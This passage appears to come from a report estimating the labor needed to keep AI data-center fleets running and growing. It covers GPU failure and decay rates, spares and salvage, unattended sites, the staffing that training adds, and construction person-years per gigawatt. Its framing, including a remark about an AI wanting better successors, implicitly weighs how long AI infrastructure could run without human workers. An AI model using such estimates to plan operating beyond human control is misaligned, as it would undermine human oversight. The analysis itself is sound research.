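| Meta, Salpekar and colleagues | about 32,000 | about 74 days (calculated) | 214 interruptions from GPUs and their memory | 3% |
| Lablup | 504 | 55 days | 10 GPU error events | 13% |
| Delta, Cui and colleagues | 848 | 855 days | 6 GPUs with uncorrectable memory errors | 0.3% |
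| Meta research, Kokolis and colleagues | about 16,000 and 8,000 | 11 months | Job failures from all hardware and system causes | 30% and 11% |
| Titan, *SSH-Net* | 18,688 | nearly 7 years | At least 11,300 replacements (calculated) | 9% |

A reasonable estimate is that 3 to 9 percent of GPUs fail permanently each year, with 5 percent as a middle value. Counts of interruptions would overstate this rate, and Delta's memory faults cover too few kinds of failure. In the workforce formula, the replacement rate r is 20 percent for data centers that renew their computers every five years, but it could start at about 5 percent for an owner who replaced only dead chips.

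### The decay formula

Suppose a fixed fraction h of the working chips fails each year. A fleet half the size then loses half as many chips, so the losses shrink along with the fleet. The share of chips that survives after t years is

**e^(−ht)**

where e is about 2.718. Half the fleet is left when ht equals 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2.

| Failure rate h | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Half left after |
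|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 78% | 61% | 14 years |
| 9% a year | 64% | 41% | 7.7 years |
| 20% a year | 37% | 14% | 3.5 years |

The formula assumes that every chip runs alone and never ages. In real fleets, some departures from these assumptions make the fleet last longer than the formula predicts, and others make it wear out sooner.

### Spares and salvaged parts

Spares keep capacity level until they run out. Spares equal to 10 percent of the fleet last two years at a failure rate of 5 percent a year, or about 13 months at 9 percent. Lablup's cluster had 3 spare servers for 60 in use. Cui and colleagues calculate that a month-long job spanning an entire large cluster needs 5 to 20 percent more GPUs than it uses, depending on how quickly failed ones recover. A large operator may therefore already have a year or two of spares.

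Reusing parts from broken machines matters more. In a server with eight GPUs, each GPU might fail at a rate of 5 percent a year, and the other essential parts together at another 5 percent. If the owner discards the whole server at the first failure, the fleet loses servers at a rate of 8 × 5 + 5 = 45 percent a year, and half are gone in 18 months. If technicians instead combine the good parts of broken servers, the fleet declines at roughly the 5 percent rate of its GPUs and takes 14 years to halve. A repair crew of a few hundred people per gigawatt therefore keeps the chips useful for much longer.

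Salvaged parts work only in machines of compatible design, and even working parts don't always get a server running again. At Lablup, staff had replaced some hardware, but the GPU licenses had lapsed, so the servers could not rejoin the cluster and restarts failed for hours. A run-down fleet would need software that doesn't depend on a vendor's permission.

Partly broken machines can also stay in use. Three of Lablup's 63 servers accounted for more than half of all exclusions from training, often because operators worried they were slow. One slow server delays thousands of GPUs that train a model together, but it could still answer requests by itself.

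### Cooler chips and aging chips

Operators can cap a GPU's power so that it runs slower and cooler. This probably extends its life, although the evidence is indirect. Cold air entered Titan's cabinets from below, and GPUs in the top cage tended to fail sooner than those at the bottom. Meta replaced more GPUs in its more heavily used cluster. Neither comparison shows how many years a given power cap would add.

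An owner could make a fleet last longer by running half the chips and keeping the other half in dry storage as spares. If a constant 5 percent of running chips failed each year, the spares would keep output at half the original capacity for 20 years. A fleet that ran every chip from the start would produce more early on but fall below half capacity after 14 years.

But electronics often have some early failures, then a period with few, then more as age cracks solder joints and wears out components. In Titan's best-cooled cage, fewer than 5 percent of GPUs failed in the first three years. By six years, survival was still above 90 percent in the lowest positions but only a little over 60 percent in the highest. For the highest positions, this implies that the failure rate rose from below 2 percent a year to around 15 percent. Titan's bad resistors may explain part of the increase, but a fleet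 without new chips has to run well beyond the age at which most AI companies replace theirs.

If the failure rate starts at h and rises by a each year, the share of chips surviving after t years is e^(−(ht + at²/2)). With a rate that starts at 3 percent and rises by one percentage point a year, half the chips are left after 9 years, compared with 23 years at a constant 3 percent.

### Equipment that many chips share

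A working GPU is useless without power, cooling and a connection. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes several power events that made an entire fleet unusable. In the same fleet, switches caused most of the faults in the connections between GPUs. Delta had eight system-wide outages in 855 days, and GPU errors caused none. Networks caused three, the file system two, maintenance two, and a tornado that disturbed the power supply caused one.

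When nobody can repair shared equipment, its failure rate adds to that of the chips. If chips fail at 5 percent a year, the pumps and power units in their racks fail at another 5 percent, and their halls lose chillers or switchgear at another 5 percent, then the chips stop working at 15 percent a year, and half are out of use after 4.6 years. Backup units delay this but eventually fail too.

Chips behind a failed pump still work, so a crew can recover them by fitting a new pump or moving them to another rack. Pumps, valves and breakers are also far easier to stockpile, and perhaps to make, than GPUs. A staffed site therefore mainly needs spare parts to deal with failures of shared equipment, while an unattended site has no way to recover the chips.

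### Data centers that nobody can repair

Microsoft has tested a data center without staff. In spring 2018, it lowered a sealed container with 12 racks 117 feet underwater off Scotland's Orkney Islands, according to CRN's *Microsoft’s Underwater Data Center A Success; Azure Ahead*. Dry nitrogen replaced the air inside, and seawater kept the temperature steady. The servers ran for 25 months and eight days, during which nobody could reach them, according to All About Industries.

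Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft shelves its underwater data center* reports that six of 855 underwater servers failed, compared with eight of 135 in a parallel test on land. Microsoft's *Project Natick* gives the underwater failure rate as one-eighth of the rate on land. The counts are small, but if both groups had been equally reliable, the land group would have had about two failures instead of eight. The annual failure rates were 0.3 percent underwater and just under 3 percent on land. Microsoft attributes the lower underwater rate to the nitrogen and the stable temperature.

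This is good evidence that computers can run for two years without a visit if their surroundings are clean, dry and steady. It is weaker evidence about AI racks, because the container held conventional servers, which produce much less heat than a rack of 72 GPUs, and because two years is too short to show wear from age. The container also relied on power from outside. Noelle Walsh, who runs Microsoft's cloud operations, has since said the project worked but that she isn't building subsea data centers anywhere, according to TechRadar.

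Companies are now trying to run AI chips in orbit, where repair is just as hard. Google launched a refrigerator-sized satellite with four AI chips on October 1, 2026, to test how they withstand vibration, radiation and heat. The chips run for only 15 minutes at a time before they have to cool off (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Google is taking the data center race off-planet*). The experiment will last about a year. SpaceX has filed plans for up to a million data center satellites, and Blue Origin for 51,600. The startup Starcloud raised $250 million to run inference in orbit, but *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres* (Dina, 2026) describes booking the launches as the hard part.

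A solar-powered satellite needs no fuel deliveries for electricity, which removes one of the main weaknesses of a site on the ground. But SpaceX's planned AI1 satellite would have 150 kilowatts of power, according to Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026), so one gigawatt would take about 6,700 of them. Satellites in low orbit also need propellant to stay up, and operators replace old ones by launching more. An orbital fleet would therefore need both a rocket industry and a chip industry to keep running, and without them it might run down faster than a fleet on the ground.

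### How many years a fleet has

Without a chip industry, even a well-staffed fleet can keep running only for a limited time. The estimates below assume that 3 to 9 percent of chips fail in the first year and that the failure rate then rises steadily by a guessed amount each year. Failures in Titan's best-cooled positions suggest a small yearly rise, while those in its higher positions suggest two percentage points or more.

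| Case | Starting failure rate | Yearly rise | Half the chips left after | A tenth left after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 3% | 0.5 points | 12 years | 25 years |
| Middle | 5% | 1 point | 8 years | 17 years |
| Short | 9% | 2 points | 5 years | 11 years |

In the middle case, about 55 percent of chips still work after seven years, the age at which AI Impacts expects them to need replacing. Spares equal to a tenth of the fleet would add up to two years to the middle figures, and running fewer chips or keeping them cooler could add more. All three cases assume that a crew keeps salvaging parts and has enough pumps, breakers and transformers in stock. They also assume that the site keeps its power supply, although a gas-powered site would need spare turbine parts after about three years.

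An ordinary data center with no staff would probably lose most of its capacity within months, or sooner if its fuel ran out. A sealed site with its own solar power might last a few years.

A fleet that starts larger stays useful for longer as its chips wear out. If only a tenth of the roughly 30 GW of AI chips sold through 2025 still worked, they would total 3 GW, more than OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of that year.

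## What training new models adds when the fleet stays the same size

Training new models on a fleet of fixed size adds few physical workers, even though leading models are expensive and the sites that train them are large. Moving chips from inference to training changes what they compute, but the buildings still need the same guards, mechanics and power plant staff. In the workforce formula, only o, the number of operating workers per gigawatt, could change, and probably by less than a tenth. Most of the people training adds work at computers, as researchers, engineers and data workers.

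### Moving chips from one use to another

Developers can reassign chips within days. OpenAI's September 2026 report, *Research acceleration*, gives an example from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, GPU time for Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, while GPU time for other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop.

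Besides moving between training jobs, chips move between training and inference, as DeepSeek's do every night. A whole data center can also change users. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI site in Memphis with the computing capacity of about 300,000 H100s. A new tenant brings its own models and researchers, but the site still needs the same mechanics to maintain its pumps.

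*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes using this flexibility to slow AI development. In the paper's illustration, a company cuts the share of compute it uses to make models more capable from 64 to 19 percent and raises the share that serves customers from 19 to 51 percent, without buying or scrapping any chips.

Some chips used for inference are poorly suited to training. Some companies design chips mainly for inference, and older chips may have too little memory or too slow a network to train a large model efficiently. A fleet with many of these chips could move only part of its capacity to training.

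### How much compute goes to final training runs

OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between inference and research in 2025. Only part of the research half went to training the next model, because research compute also goes to small experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs that produced released models took 9.6 percent of research compute at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6 percent at the Chinese developer MiniMax and 12.3 percent at its competitor Z.ai.

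The OpenAI figure comes from an earlier Epoch AI estimate that the company spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, including roughly $500 million on final runs. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research compute spending, $141 million and $216 million over a year, when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. They didn't disclose what their final runs cost, so Denain and Wu calculated it from the amount of computation behind each released model:

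**Cost = computation ÷ (GPU's peak speed × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour**

The 3,600 converts seconds to hours. Denain and Wu generally assumed GPUs with a peak speed of just under 10^15 calculations per second, which reach 15 to 35 percent of that speed in pre-training and cost $1.50 to $3 an hour. At 25 percent of peak speed and $2 an hour, for example, a run of 10^24 calculations would take 1.1 million GPU-hours and cost about $2.2 million. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn from these ranges. They also matched each year of spending to models released a quarter later, because companies pay for the compute months before a release.

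MiniMax's share is the least certain of the three because it depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the estimate falls to about 12 percent. All three figures measure spending rather than computation. Experiments leave GPUs idle more often than final runs do, while researchers wait or fix failed jobs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending.

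If OpenAI's 2024 share still held in 2025, final training runs took about 5 percent of its total compute in 2025. A final run may occupy much more of the fleet than that while it runs. But most research jobs are smaller, and a broken server stops only the job using it. The special demands of very large runs therefore apply to a minority of the fleet's work.

### What one failure does to a training run

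A copy of a model that serves users might occupy one server or one rack. If a chip fails, that copy stops and software sends its requests to other copies. A large training run, by contrast, uses thousands of chips together. Each chip works on part of the data or holds part of the model, and the chips combine their results at every step before starting the next. If one chip fails, the others have to wait.

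Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. To avoid starting over, engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model and everything needed to resume training. After a failure, the software loads the last checkpoint and repeats the work done after that checkpoint was saved.

Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely means repeating more work. A common approximation for the best interval between checkpoints is

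**√(2CM)**

where C is how long training pauses for each checkpoint and M is the average time between failures. If a pause lasts half a minute and failures come every 186 minutes, as at Meta, the best interval is about 14 minutes. Saving and repeated work then take about 7 percent of the run, plus the time for restarts. Meta's paper on Llama 3 reports that training was making progress more than 90 percent of the time.

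A run with ten times as many equally reliable chips would fail about every 19 minutes. If each restart took ten minutes, restarts alone would take up more than half the run. More technicians couldn't solve this, because nobody can replace a server that quickly. The solution is mostly software. Meta's newer method for 100,000 GPUs, described by Salpekar and colleagues, divides the chips into groups that each hold a complete copy of the model, so the other groups can continue when one fails.

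### Spare machines and repair crews

Operators of large training runs keep spare servers switched on and connected, so that software can replace a failed server in minutes and a technician can repair it later. The number of spares needed is roughly the number of servers that fail each day times the number of days a repair takes.

The Llama 3 run used about 2,000 servers and had about eight unexpected interruptions a day. Even if every interruption put a server out of service, a three-day repair time would require only 23 spares, or about 1 percent of the servers. A two-week repair time would require 109, or 5 percent. Slower repairs therefore require more spare servers, but not a larger crew. Larsen and Dean count spares, downtime and new racks that haven't started work as idle compute, and their illustration allows 7 percent for all three together.

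Software also handles most of the recovery. According to Meta's paper, the Llama 3 run needed significant manual intervention only three times in the 54 days.

The same numbers give a rough upper limit on the extra repair staff. If every unexpected interruption took a technician two hours of hands-on work, repairs would take about 109 hours a week, or fewer than three full-time jobs. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 16,384 of them need about 28 megawatts by Epoch AI's ratio of facility power to GPU power. At this rate, a gigawatt would need about 100 technicians. Even if inference required none of these repairs, training would add only 8 percent to the middle estimate of 1,250 operating workers per gigawatt.

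The real addition is probably much smaller, because many of the interruptions needed no physical repair and chips also break while they serve users. But training makes some faults, such as a slow server, more urgent. Operators of a run-down fleet with few spares could still train models, but they would have to use fewer chips and accept longer runs.

### Dense networks and steady power

Chips that serve users mostly exchange data within one copy of the model. In a large training run, data also has to pass between thousands of servers at every step, which requires many more fast switches and optical cables. Most of the labor for this network goes into making and installing it. After that, technicians have a modest amount of extra work cleaning connectors and replacing faulty links.

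Some training doesn't need the whole network to work at full speed. Denain and Wu note that reinforcement learning relies heavily on inference, because the model has to produce many attempts to learn from. Separate groups of servers can generate these attempts, and losing one group disrupts training only slightly.

Training makes power harder to manage than inference does. Changes in demand from thousands of separate inference requests partly cancel out, but chips in a training run pause and resume together, for instance while saving a checkpoint. Meta's "The Llama 3 Herd of Models" describes sudden swings of tens of megawatts. Operators can smooth these with batteries or capacitors, or with software that keeps the chips busy during pauses. The swings matter most at a site with its own small power supply, which has no large grid to absorb them. The extra equipment needs occasional inspection,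 but this is unlikely to require a new department.

Training also has more flexible timing than inference. During a power outage, users can't get answers, but a training run can resume later from its last checkpoint. A solar-powered fleet could train mainly at midday and save its batteries for inference at night, although each model would take longer to finish.

### Researchers, engineers and data workers

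Training new models needs people to decide what to try, design the model, write and repair the code, and judge the results. It also needs data workers, who write sample answers, compare a model's responses, and create tasks with a way to check the solution. Specialist companies supply many of the data workers as contractors.

Suppose one leading developer relies on 5,000 researchers and engineers and the equivalent of 20,000 full-time data workers. Both figures are assumptions, and the second is especially uncertain because much of the work is part-time. At the middle rate, OpenAI's fleet of 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 would need about 2,400 operating workers. Under these assumptions, training involves about ten times as many people working at computers as it takes to run the whole fleet.

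The workforce formula leaves out the researchers who train new models because their number doesn't depend directly on how many gigawatts the fleet uses. A team could train a model on a fleet twice as large without doubling its staff. If every researcher stopped work, the existing models would still have power and cooling and would go on answering requests, though the loss would be important to an AI that wanted better successors.

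Researchers also do the kind of work that AI can take over without robots.

### How much of the research AI already does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates that Claude, the company's model, led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. Leading means that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Anthropic's estimate weights tasks by how long people would spend on them and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

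OpenAI instead measures how often AI agents succeed at tasks that researchers chose to give them. Its November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates that in October agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. As The Rundown AI points out, researchers may also have become better at choosing suitable tasks, so better models may not explain all of the increase.

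*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference. Watching runs for errors is one of the round-the-clock jobs that training adds, and agents can already do much of it.

People still direct much of the work. OpenAI's September report found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents produced, and people still decided which ideas to pursue. But agents had taken over so much troubleshooting that one team stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments.

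This help already seems to speed up progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers tentatively attribute about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance and are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. The estimated rate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 times when it includes models from other developers. Still, the assessment suggests that a developer can get better models sooner without a matching increase in builders and chipmakers.

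None of this shows that a company could dismiss 26 percent of its researchers. They may use the time they save to run more experiments, and someone has to check the results. The agents also use computing capacity that could otherwise train models or serve customers.

### When training needs more chips

On a fixed fleet, larger models take longer to train. One gigawatt of H100s running at a quarter of their peak speed could complete a run of 10^26 calculations in about eight days. If each new model took four times as much computation as the last, the next three would take 32, 128 and 512 days. Epoch AI notes that companies can still research and train new models with a fixed amount of compute, and better training methods could shorten these times. But a developer would eventually have to accept slower growth in model size or get more chips.

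Developers have chosen to add chips. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, which Epoch AI says roughly matches the growth of the largest training runs. OpenAI's power capacity tripled each year, so for every gigawatt in use at the start of a year, builders had to add two more by the end.

The physical workforce rises sharply if the fleet grows. At CSIS's figure of about 5 person-years of construction per megawatt, adding two gigawatts takes about 10,000 person-years. If half the new capacity goes to research and training, that half accounts for about 5,000 person-years, while moving an existing gigawatt to training requires at most about 100 extra technicians. Making the new chips and servers also requires more factory work.

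## Construction labor for each new gigawatt

The CSIS figure of about 5 person-years per megawatt covers only the crews who build the data center. A new gigawatt also needs a power supply, and factories have to make the transformers, turbines and chillers that go into both. In the workforce formula, all of this labor belongs in b, the person-years of building work per gigawatt.

### From bare ground to working servers

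Equipment operators start by grading the land, which can cover hundreds of acres, and digging trenches for power cables, fiber and water pipes. Concrete crews pour the foundations, sometimes for days without a break. Ironworkers and welders then put up the steel frame, and crane operators lift transformers into place, which may weigh hundreds of tons, according to CSIS, a Washington think tank.

Electricians install the switchgear and backup power and run cables to every rack, while pipefitters weld the coolant pipes. Technicians then test the power, cooling and controls together, a stage called commissioning. On a large campus these stages overlap, because crews finish their part of one building and move to the next.

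A single building can take about a year. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) lists a 484,960-square-foot building at the Stargate site in Abilene, with a planned start in March 2025 and completion in March 2026. Crews working around the clock finished the first two buildings there in 12 months, the fastest timeline Cleanview has measured, according to its *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. The site then went offline for days at a time during its first winter because of problems with power and cooling equipment.

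A whole campus takes longer. In *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, Dwarkesh Patel and Romeo Dean (2025) estimate that a new data center of a gigawatt or more takes about two years. Connecting a large new power source to the US grid takes over five years, which is one reason some developers build their own gas plants.

### How CSIS gets 11,000 person-years

CSIS uses 5 on-site person-years per megawatt for a data center, 6 for power generation and 0.05 for transmission. The transmission figure looks odd, since the labor for a power line depends mostly on its length, but an appendix confirms that all three figures are per megawatt. At these rates, one gigawatt takes 5,000 person-years for the data center, 6,000 for generation and 50 for transmission. Fifty person-years might be enough to build a short connection to an existing line, but hardly a new line across a state.

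These totals are assumptions. CSIS writes in its appendix that "we set" them, and doesn't derive them from the records of finished sites. It then divided each total among ten groups of workers. That split has some evidence behind it, because CSIS based it on federal data about building contractors for data centers, and on National Renewable Energy Laboratory models for power.

Electricians account for an estimated 1,800 hours of work per megawatt (0.9 person-years), or 18 percent of the data center total. This estimate may be too low. The electricians' union says 45 to 70 percent of a data center's construction budget goes to electrical subcontractors (Insurance Journal, 2026), although part of that money pays for equipment.

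In its highest scenario, CSIS expects 50 GW of new generating capacity by 2030. At 11 person-years per megawatt, building it would take 550,000 person-years, or 110,000 workers at a time if the work is spread evenly over five years. CSIS's own estimate for that scenario is about 140,000 additional skilled workers by 2030.

### The hours worked in Abilene

Abilene is the best place to check these numbers because the companies there have published both headcounts and hours. Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported over 1,000 construction workers on site in January 2025. Crusoe (2025), the developer, reported about 2,000 a day in March and more than 7,000 in December. By late June 2026, the project had used nearly 20 million worker-hours and had up to 9,000 people on site, according to *Facts About Construction Safety in Abilene* (Souders, 2026).

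At 2,000 hours per person-year, 20 million hours is 10,000 person-years. The headcounts give about 8,000 calendar years of work by June 2026, if the crew started from zero in September 2024 and grew steadily between the reported dates. The two results match if people worked about 50 hours a week, which is believable on a rushed project.

The site was still under construction in June. Epoch AI's *Changelog* estimates that only about 300 MW of facility power was operational in late April, and it pushed the expected opening of the last two of the eight buildings back from July to November. By November 1, the site had 824 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Multiplying by 1.4 for cooling and losses gives about 1.15 GW of facility power.

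Crews may have needed another 4 to 6 million hours after June to get there. That guess is consistent with *Safety is not a metric. It's a culture* (Stiles, 2026), which gives nearly 23 million hours for all of Crusoe's Texas campuses under construction. The total would then be 12,000 to 13,000 person-years, or roughly 11,000 per gigawatt.

This equals the CSIS total by coincidence. More than half of the CSIS figure is for power plants, while Abilene's gas turbines supply only part of its power. Building the data center therefore seems to have taken about twice the 5,000 person-years per gigawatt that CSIS assumes. A slower project might take fewer person-years, since long shifts tire workers and crews who rush have more mistakes to fix.

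### Why a headcount isn't a number of person-years

Patel and Dean scale Abilene's workforce of over 5,000 for 1.2 GW to 417,000 people for 100 GW, which they call a naive estimate. That many people would be at work if 100 GW were under construction at once and every site had as many workers per gigawatt as Abilene did then. With Abilene's later peak of 9,000, the same calculation gives 750,000.

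Neither headcount shows how long the work takes. At 11,000 person-years per gigawatt, building 100 GW of data centers takes 1.1 million person-years, which could be 550,000 people working for two years or 110,000 working for ten.

Peak headcounts are even easier to misread. *The Real Bottleneck for Data Centers Isn’t Power, It’s People* (YazdanPanah, 2026) cites a study that puts peak employment at 0.7 to 2.0 workers per megawatt, with 18 to 36 months of construction per building. Even if the peak crew worked for the whole project, the total would be only 1 to 6 person-years per megawatt, and real crews are much smaller than their peak for most of a project.

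The article's own example is far above that range. Its modeled 64 MW building takes 1.1 million labor hours over 20 months, with 317 workers on average and about 750 at the peak. This is 12 workers per megawatt at the peak and 8.6 person-years per megawatt overall. Abilene's peak was between 7 and 8 workers per megawatt. The lower range might describe campuses that add one building at a time for many years, with only a small part of their final capacity under construction at any one time, but it is too low for a site like Abilene.

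Virginia's auditors at JLARC found that constructing a data center building takes 12 to 18 months and about 1,500 workers at the peak. If the average crew is 42 percent of the peak, as in YazdanPanah's example, a 15-month project takes about 800 person-years. For a 68 MW building, that is 12 person-years per megawatt.

Construction jobs at any one site are temporary, but the work continues as long as companies keep adding data centers. Electricians who finish in Abilene can move to the next campus. Patel and Dean quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as wanting to produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week. At 11,000 person-years per gigawatt, that pace would employ about 570,000 people on data center sites for as long as it continued. If growth stopped, nearly all of them would have to find other work, while the existing data centers kept running.

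### Georgia's 28,350 construction jobs

A state audit in Georgia is often cited for the ratio of construction jobs to permanent ones. *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (Justice and Shepherd, 2025), a University of Georgia study for the auditors, estimates 28,350 construction jobs and 5,471 operating jobs in 2025. Most of the operating jobs and nearly half of the construction jobs are not at data centers.

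| Jobs in Georgia, 2025 | Construction | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| At the data centers | 15,809 | 1,873 |
| At suppliers | 4,954 | 1,815 |
| From workers' and suppliers' household spending | 7,587 | 1,783 |
| **Total** | **28,350** | **5,471** |

These job figures are estimates, not head counts. The researchers estimated that companies would spend $3.3 billion on construction and used an economic model to convert that into jobs, at 4.75 construction jobs per million dollars. They projected operating jobs from each data center's floor area, power and type.

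In January 2026, the auditors replaced the totals in their summary with 8,505 construction jobs and 1,641 operating jobs. The revised summary, the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025), explains that these are the 30 percent of jobs that the researchers attribute to the state's tax exemption. GPB (2026), Georgia's public broadcaster, instead reported them as the jobs data centers had actually produced and said there was no explanation for the error. The other 70 percent of the work also took place, but would have done so without the exemption, so the relevant figure for estimating labor is still the 15,809 people on construction sites.

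Jones (2026), in *How Many Jobs Does a Data Center Create?*, treats the original totals as counts and concludes that there are five construction jobs for every permanent one. For jobs at data centers alone, the ratio is more than eight to one. Both ratios change with how fast the state is building data centers.

For the same reason, we can't get b by dividing Georgia's builders by its recent growth. Customers in the Atlanta area took up about 700 MW of new capacity in 2024, which would imply 22 person-years per megawatt. But in a growing market, many of the builders counted in any one year are working on larger sites that will open later.

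Georgia's ratio of 4.75 jobs per million dollars is more useful. The Texas filing estimates that one Abilene building will cost $292 million, which implies about 1,400 person-years of work, or 11,000 for eight such buildings. This is close to the result from hours worked, but the match may be partly luck because the filing is an early estimate and may leave out some of the equipment.

### Labor for the power supply

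A single figure of 6 person-years per megawatt can't fit every kind of power plant, and it seems high for gas. Jenson and colleagues' broad figure for gas power is 4.4 jobs per megawatt, which includes jobs at equipment makers and even shops. If an average of 800 people built a one-gigawatt gas plant in two and a half years, it would take 2,000 person-years. The crew size is an assumption, but it gives a reasonable low case.

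Solar power can take much more labor, because a site needs far more panel capacity than the power it draws. Patel and Dean estimate that a one-gigawatt data center running only on solar needs 4 to 7 GW of panels, plus batteries. They say it would take 30,000 people to install the panels and batteries across 20,000 acres, but don't say for how long. At 6 person-years per megawatt, 5 GW of panels would take 30,000 person-years, or one year of work for 30,000 people.

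How the panels are mounted makes a large difference. The figure of 30,000 is based on panels that turn to follow the sun. Fixed panels can be packed more tightly, and Patel and Dean cite an estimate of only about 6,000 acres and a few thousand workers for them. The site would need more panels to make up for the lower output, but panels are cheap compared with the time it takes to install them.

### Factories for transformers, turbines and chillers

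Construction job counts include the workers who install the heavy equipment but not those who manufacture it. Georgia's estimate of supplier jobs also leaves out most of the manufacturing workers, because it only includes jobs within the state.

The cost of the equipment gives a rough idea of the labor. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Abilene at $31.2 billion, or about $27 billion per gigawatt of facility power. Patel and Dean estimate that chips account for 60 to 70 percent of a data center's cost. If everything else accounts for 30 percent, it costs about $8 billion per gigawatt. If half of that buys transformers, switchgear, generators and cooling equipment, they cost about $4 billion per gigawatt. Gas turbines add about $1 billion, since the three largest manufacturers expect to earn $100 billion from around 100 GW over five years.

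The equipment total is then $5 billion per gigawatt. If factories sell $500,000 of equipment per worker per year, making it takes 10,000 person-years, about as much labor as building the data center. This estimate could easily be 5,000 if the equipment costs half as much, or 15,000 if sales per worker are a third lower. It excludes the people who mine the copper and make the steel.

The factories also limit how fast a fleet can grow. The turbine makers plan to supply about 20 GW a year to all their customers combined. A fleet that added more gas power than that would need new turbine factories first, and b does not include the labor to build them. Manufacturers have been slow to expand because they expanded in the early 2000s, when electricity demand seemed about to soar, and were left with far too much capacity.

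### What prefabrication saves

Factories can also do some of the work that crews normally do on site. Rosendin, an electrical contractor at Abilene, had a subsidiary build 60 percent of the electrical infrastructure elsewhere, so crews could connect finished units instead of assembling them from parts. Construction Digest reports that this greatly reduced the labor needed at the site.

Prefabrication moves much of this labor to factories rather than eliminating it. Suppose electrical work takes 40 of every 100 hours on site, and 60 percent of that work moves to a factory that does it in three-quarters of the time. Site labor then falls by 24 hours, but factory labor rises by 18, so the total falls by only 6 percent. Prefabrication still helps where electricians are scarce, because factory workers can specialize in one task and live near their jobs.

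Abilene's 11,000 person-years per gigawatt already reflect this saving, at least for on-site work. Larger savings would require a more standardized design. Patel and Dean imagine factories that ship whole computing halls with the racks, cooling and power equipment already wired, so crews only have to slide the modules into place. Crusoe's own equipment factories are a modest start. Stiles reports just over 356,000 hours of work there, less than 2 percent of the hours at Crusoe's Texas construction sites.

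### The labor shortage of 2026

The US construction industry needs about 349,000 additional workers in 2026 to meet demand, according to a trade association estimate that YazdanPanah cites. In a 2025 survey, 92 percent of construction firms that were hiring had trouble finding qualified people, and 45 percent said shortages had delayed projects.

Data centers can often outbid other employers for workers. In the states where data center construction is booming, pay for skilled trades is rising faster than in homebuilding (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Millennials waiting on starter homes got more bad news Friday*). One homebuilder told Insurance Journal that houses now take two months longer to finish than before the data centers came. Workers who travel to a site also need housing. Average rent in Abilene rose nearly 50 percent in a year (Hunt, McAfee and Walden, 2026, *Officials say data centers can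 boost local economies*), and some data center workers have asked a homeless shelter for help finding apartments.

Forecasts of the shortage differ mainly because they cover different jobs. Goldman Sachs expects the US to need 760,000 more power and grid workers by 2030, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Goldman sees an AI bottleneck that can't be vibe-coded away*. That is more than five times the highest CSIS estimate, which covers only construction for AI. An analysis for OpenAI found that the company's plans would require 20 percent of the country's current skilled trades workforce over five years, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI*. Twenty percent of the country's electricians, who number about 800,000, would be 160,000 people.

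Training can't close the gap quickly. Electrician apprenticeships take four to five years, so people who start now will qualify around 2031. Potential instructors can often earn more on construction sites. According to CSIS, electricians with data center experience typically earn $80,000 to $120,000, compared with $50,000 to $70,000 for instructors.

Employers can also hire from related industries such as telecommunications and utility grid operations, as the staffing company Kelly Services recommends (Kalser, 2026, *Data center employers face acute shortage of skilled workers, report finds*). But existing data centers depend on grid workers for their power, so hiring those workers away to expand the fleet could make its power supply less reliable.

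A labor shortage mostly raises wages and delays projects. It can also increase the person-years each gigawatt takes, because inexperienced crews need more hours for the same work.

### Low, middle and high values for b

The table gives estimates per gigawatt of facility power for a site that runs on gas. For the data center, the low value is the CSIS figure. The middle value is close to YazdanPanah's example and somewhat below the Abilene figure, on the assumption that most projects are less rushed than Abilene. For the power supply, the high value is the CSIS figure plus a quarter to account for spare turbines.

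| Person-years per GW | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center construction | 5,000 | 9,000 | 12,000 |
| Power supply construction | 2,000 | 6,000 | 7,500 |
| Equipment factories | 5,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| **Total (b), rounded** | **12,000** | **25,000** | **35,000** |

The factory row is the least certain, because it rests on assumed costs and sales per worker. Without it, the middle value is 15,000.

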